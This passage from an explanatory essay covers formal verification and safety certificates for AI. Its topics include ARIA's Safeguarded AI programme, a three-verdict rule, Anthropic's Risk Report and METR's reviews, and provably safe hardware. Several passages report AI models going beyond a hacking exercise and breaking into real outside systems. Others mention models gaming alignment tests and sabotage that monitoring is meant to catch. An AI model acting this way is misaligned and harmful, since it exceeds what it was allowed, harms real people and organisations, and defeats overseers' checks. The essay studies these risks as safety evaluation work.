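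They also concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells, and no one can derive those from the laws of physics alone. For a system that designs drugs, someone would still have to work out the relevant biology.

### Proving the part that can be modeled

Developers don't always have to verify the learned component, because a filter can block its unsafe actions. In the car, a neural network could choose the speed and direction. The filter would let a command through only if the car could still stop in time afterward, and would otherwise brake. The proof works for any network, however large, but it still depends on the brakes working and the measured distance to the nearest obstacle being accurate. If a second network finds obstacles in camera images, no formula defines what it should find, so developers have to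 estimate from tests how often it misses one.

In the framework's self-driving car example, monitors also check during driving whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If the brakes respond more weakly than expected, the car could slow down before the difference becomes dangerous. This works for assumptions that sensors can check in time.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved toward systems that are easier to model. It originally set aside £18 million for a team that would develop specialized machine learning, but David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, canceled this part just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The money went to the programme's tools for modeling and verification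 instead.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and under Ammann it is starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple said one reason for turning to computer systems was that they produce results faster. Computer systems are also easier to describe exactly than a power grid or a hospital, because people designed them to follow definite rules. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

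The programme still aims to cover learned systems, and its tools are meant to handle neural certificates, which are functions that a network learns and that prove a property if they pass certain checks. Ammann's example is a neural network that controls a power grid, where nobody could write a stability proof by hand. The competition already has some tasks with neural certificates, though their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and describe systems with two to six variables.

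As of early December 2026, Ammann's programme was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams must state which attacks and assumptions each proof covers. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group then attacks every verified system. If the proofs are correct, any successful attack must exploit something the specification or model left out.

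## What an evaluator may conclude from a certificate or its absence

An evaluator who demands proofs has to decide what to conclude when a developer supplies one and when nobody can. For an exact safety claim, there are three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | What the evaluator has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| certificate accepted | a proof of the agreed formal statement that passes the checker | the statement is true if the trusted base is sound |
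| counterexample accepted | a violation that anyone can confirm | the claim is false |
| undetermined | neither | the claim may be true or false |

A verdict applies only to the exact statement the evaluator checked. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. One such run refutes "Mythos 5 never acts outside its task". The 43 runs together also suggest a rate of about 11% to 35% in similar tests. But they don't refute "the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5 is low", because that claim doesn't specify what behavior would contradict it.

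An evaluator could also end up with both a certificate and a counterexample. If the counterexample occurs in the formal model, the checker or the theory must be faulty. If it occurs only in the real system, the model doesn't match the system. In both cases the evaluator should withdraw approval before looking for the fault.

### Why "undetermined" has to remain an option

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) applies a similar rule to what AI systems tell the public. When the stakes are high, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it supplies a certificate that outsiders can inspect and dispute. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". Jülich calls this a Brouwerian constraint, after the founder of the constructive reading of logic.

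The paper includes a short proof that the rule can't do without "Undetermined" in general:

1. Suppose a system answers "Asserted" or "Denied" in every case within some scope, and attaches a certificate to every answer.
2. Suppose the checker accepts all these certificates, and accepts only certificates that establish the answer.
3. Then anyone can decide the claim in every case by running the system and checking the certificate.

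If the claim is "this program is safe" and the scope is all programs, step 3 is impossible, so no such system exists. The argument needs certificates for both answers, since otherwise a system could answer "unsafe" for every program without proving it.

An evaluator can eliminate the "undetermined" verdict by narrowing the scope, for example to programs that all use the same proven filter. An evaluator can also keep the verdict but make permission a yes-or-no decision, for example by refusing it for both "undetermined" and "counterexample accepted". The evaluator should still record which verdict led to a refusal, because a developer with an unproved system needs to respond differently from a developer with an unsafe one.

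Jülich illustrates the rule with an invented chatbot that people ask whether a minister is corrupt. The chatbot computes how strongly the public record supports the accusation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and may assert the accusation only if the score is provably at least 0.7. At first it can prove only that the score lies between 0.42 and 0.81, so it answers "Undetermined". After an official inquiry the bounds are 0.76 and 0.84, so it may assert the accusation. If the inquiry had cleared the minister and the bounds were 0.12 and 0.29, the chatbot would have to deny the accusation.

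The certificate shows only that the score is above 0.7 given certain records. It doesn't show that the minister took bribes, or that the score is a good measure of corruption. Likewise, a developer who certified that a model's "safety score" exceeds 0.7 would not have shown that the score is a good measure of safety.

Jülich contributes the definitions, the proof and this example. A wrapper that would enforce the rule on a real language model is only a proposal. Jülich concedes that rigorous bounds on large transformers are too loose to prove much, and would also accept statistical guarantees, which depend on new cases resembling earlier ones.

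### What a missing certificate should trigger

Under Jülich's rule, every "Undetermined" must come with one of four reasons. A safety evaluator could use them to choose the next step:

| Reason | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| too little evidence | nobody has measured the brakes on ice | measure them |
| outside the scope | the certificate is for an older version of the code | certify the version in use |
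| the bounds don't settle it | the claim is *y* ≤ 1.5, but the method proves only *y* ≤ 2 | use a tighter method or change the design |
| the budget ran out | the prover stopped after an hour | allow more time or change the design |

Until then, the evaluator could restrict the system, for instance by cutting off its internet access or having a person approve each action. Jülich warns that without a fixed procedure for escalation, "Undetermined" can become a loophole or an excuse for delay.

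A failed search for a proof can be evidence against a safety claim, though it doesn't settle the claim. Suppose 95% of the components that developers submit are safe, and an AI prover can certify one in ten of the safe ones. If it fails on a component, the chance that the component is safe drops only from 95% to about 94%. If the prover can certify nine in ten, a failure lowers the chance to about 66%. So as AI systems get better at verifying ordinary software, a missing certificate becomes stronger evidence that the software is unsafe. Provers almost always fail on claims about what a large language model will do, so a missing certificate for such a claim is hardly evidence against it.

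### A real claim: "the risk is low"

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models as of 15 July. It judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning roughly that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, to be "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous rating was "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests this judgment on eight claims, shortened here:

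| Claim | Main support it could have |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | measurement |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | measurement and judgment |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior is very unlikely | judgment, with some measurement |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low | judgment, with some measurement |
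| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | certificates for some safeguards, measurement for others |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | as for claim 5, but with more judgment |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | judgment |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment is low | certificates for training records, judgment about people |

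Certificates are most useful for claims 5 and 6. Anthropic's safeguards include sandboxes and protection of the model's weights. A developer could try to prove a claim about ordinary software, such as "No program in the sandbox can reach the network except through the proxy." Anthropic also monitors records of its models' actions. How often this monitoring detects sabotage is a rate, so someone has to measure it on examples. For claim 8, a cryptographic proof of learning could show that a model came from the declared data, but it could not rule out that someone had planted something harmful in those data.

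Claim 3 relies partly on experience with earlier models and on experiments with deliberately adversarial training. An evaluator has to judge how far this evidence applies to a new model. For claim 7, a proof could show that the safeguards cover every threat on the list, but not that the list is complete.

The report also contains Claude's review of the argument. Unlike a proof, this review is only as good as Claude's judgment and honesty.

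METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

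Under the three-verdict rule, the claim "the risk is low" is undetermined, since nobody has a proof or a counterexample. Jurkovic and colleagues think the claim is probably true, which is compatible with that verdict, but their main reason will weaken as models become more capable. Certificates for the sandboxes would then matter more, because they don't depend on the model inside being weak.

METR's other reviews also distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. In November, after seeing extensive non-public data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already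 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even a claim about existing records can be hard to settle. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude's review of these found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The collection is finite, so a reliable test of every transcript would settle whether there were more. But the first scan could have missed an incident, and Claude could have misread one.

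Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Even good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

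This is a fair objection to demanding a certificate for "the risk is low". It applies less to the claim about the sandbox, which is already precise enough to formalize. An evaluator can ask for a proof of that claim now while researchers work out how to measure the rest.

### A proof inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. Anthropic's eight claims have roughly this structure.

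Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent won't send secret files to outsiders. All the agent's traffic is supposed to go through a proxy that blocks unapproved addresses. The company estimates the chance of a leak in the coming year, then obtains a proof that the proxy's program blocks every unapproved address:

| How files could get out | Chance before the proof | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
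| a bug in the proxy's program | 5% | 0.1% |
| a connection that bypasses the proxy | 3% | 3% |
| an approved website that passes data on | 2% | 2% |
| total, at most | 10% | 5.1% |

The remaining 0.1% allows for faults in the checker, the formal statement or the hardware. The proof removes nearly all the risk from one branch and cuts the total risk by almost half. A better proof of the same statement couldn't bring the total below 5%, so the company should now work on the other two branches.

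The proof also depends on assumptions, for example that the machine runs the version of the program the proof covers. Each assumption should have its own entry in the safety case, with evidence and a date for rechecking it. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A proof about the test environment as designed could still have been valid. An automatic check before each run that no outside address responds would probably have caught the mistake.

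### Who writes the statement, and who pays

The developer knows the system best but benefits from choosing a statement that is easy to prove. The file manager's developer could certify that every reply is one of the three actions, which is true even of a program that deletes the backup on request. Jülich points out that a vendor can also change how often its system answers "Undetermined" by narrowing the scope, cutting the computing budget or changing what counts as a witness. Jülich therefore wants controls on any change to these settings, and wants outside auditors to be able to inspect the settings and have full or shared control of the checker.

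In a reasonable division of labor, the evaluator writes the requirement and approves its formal statement before seeing any proof, the developer lists the assumptions about the system, and a separate group looks for bad behavior that the statement allows. The evaluator should also publish the full list of requirements next to the certificates, so that readers can see when a proof is missing even if the developer has supplied ten easy ones. Where the statement involves a choice of values, such as how much risk is acceptable, Jülich argues that legal, democratic or professional bodies must make that choice, because it can't be settled mathematically.

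The consequences of each verdict also affect developers' incentives. If "undetermined" leads to the same permission as a certificate, few developers will produce proofs. If a counterexample blocks a release but "undetermined" doesn't, developers are better off not looking for counterexamples. An evaluator can reduce both problems by attaching real restrictions to "undetermined" and by running its own searches for counterexamples.

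A rule that admits only certified systems also excludes safe systems that nobody can prove safe. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 950 are safe, and can certify 600 of the safe ones. The rule keeps out all 50 unsafe systems but also 350 safe ones. It is better than admitting everything if an unsafe system does more than seven times as much harm as a safe one does good. That is unlikely for spelling checkers but easily true of machines that synthesize DNA. Jülich likewise wants the rule only where mistakes would do serious harm, and accepts that models without such guarantees will always be cheaper to run.

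Developers who know the rule in advance can avoid some of the 350 rejections by building their systems to be provable, for example by putting a filter around a component they can't verify. The resulting programs are slower or have fewer features. Filtering doesn't help when the danger comes from something no filter can recognize, such as a chatbot's skill at manipulating people.

### Hardware that runs only proven programs

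Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal relies on hardware for enforcement. AI would first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then turn them into programs with proofs attached. A global industry standard would require powerful hardware to check these proofs and run only programs whose proofs pass. Before a drone or a factory acts, secure hardware would also check that the action follows the rules. Higher-level rules would govern changes to these rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

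The proposal's main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The group would need a proof of safety at every stage. Without one, the design software would not produce the virus's DNA, the data center would not run the software, the synthesis machine would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off to spread the virus. One working barrier could be enough to stop the attack.

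"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that requiring proofs of safety is the only way to guarantee control of highly capable AI, and that where no such proof exists, malicious AI will very likely find a vulnerability. The second claim is too strong in general, because some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory. It is more plausible as a prediction about large, complicated software that nobody has verified.

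The virus example also requires a definition of "safe for humans" that a DNA synthesis machine could check, and nobody has one. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state, like the one about computer credentials. A synthesis machine could similarly carry a proof that it rejects every order containing a sequence on an official list, which would stop known viruses but not a new one.

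Another objection is that today's most capable AI systems are neural networks too big to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expected this problem. They predicted, "controversially" in their own word, that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks. Instead, people would use networks to find algorithms and proofs, then run the resulting programs. AI systems have since taken the first step by writing verified compilers and compression software. But nobody has converted a language model's general abilities into ordinary code, so for now a strict hardware rule would mean giving up the most capable systems or certifying only the filters around them.

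Tegmark and Omohundro also compare the hardware's guarantee to a law of physics, since a machine that can't run uncertified code is safe no matter how intelligent the code's author is. But someone with physical access to the machine may be able to alter it. Still, a proof checker they mention is only 300 lines of Python, and a chip that does little besides run it would be far easier to inspect than a whole data center.

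Coverage is probably the hardest problem, because existing chips don't check proofs and a country or company that rejects the standard could keep making chips without the check. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the requirement to chip factories, but that requires the kind of international agreement that Ammann now considers less likely to come in time. However, Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A laboratory whose doors and machines are controlled only by proven software is harder to attack even if no other laboratory does the same.
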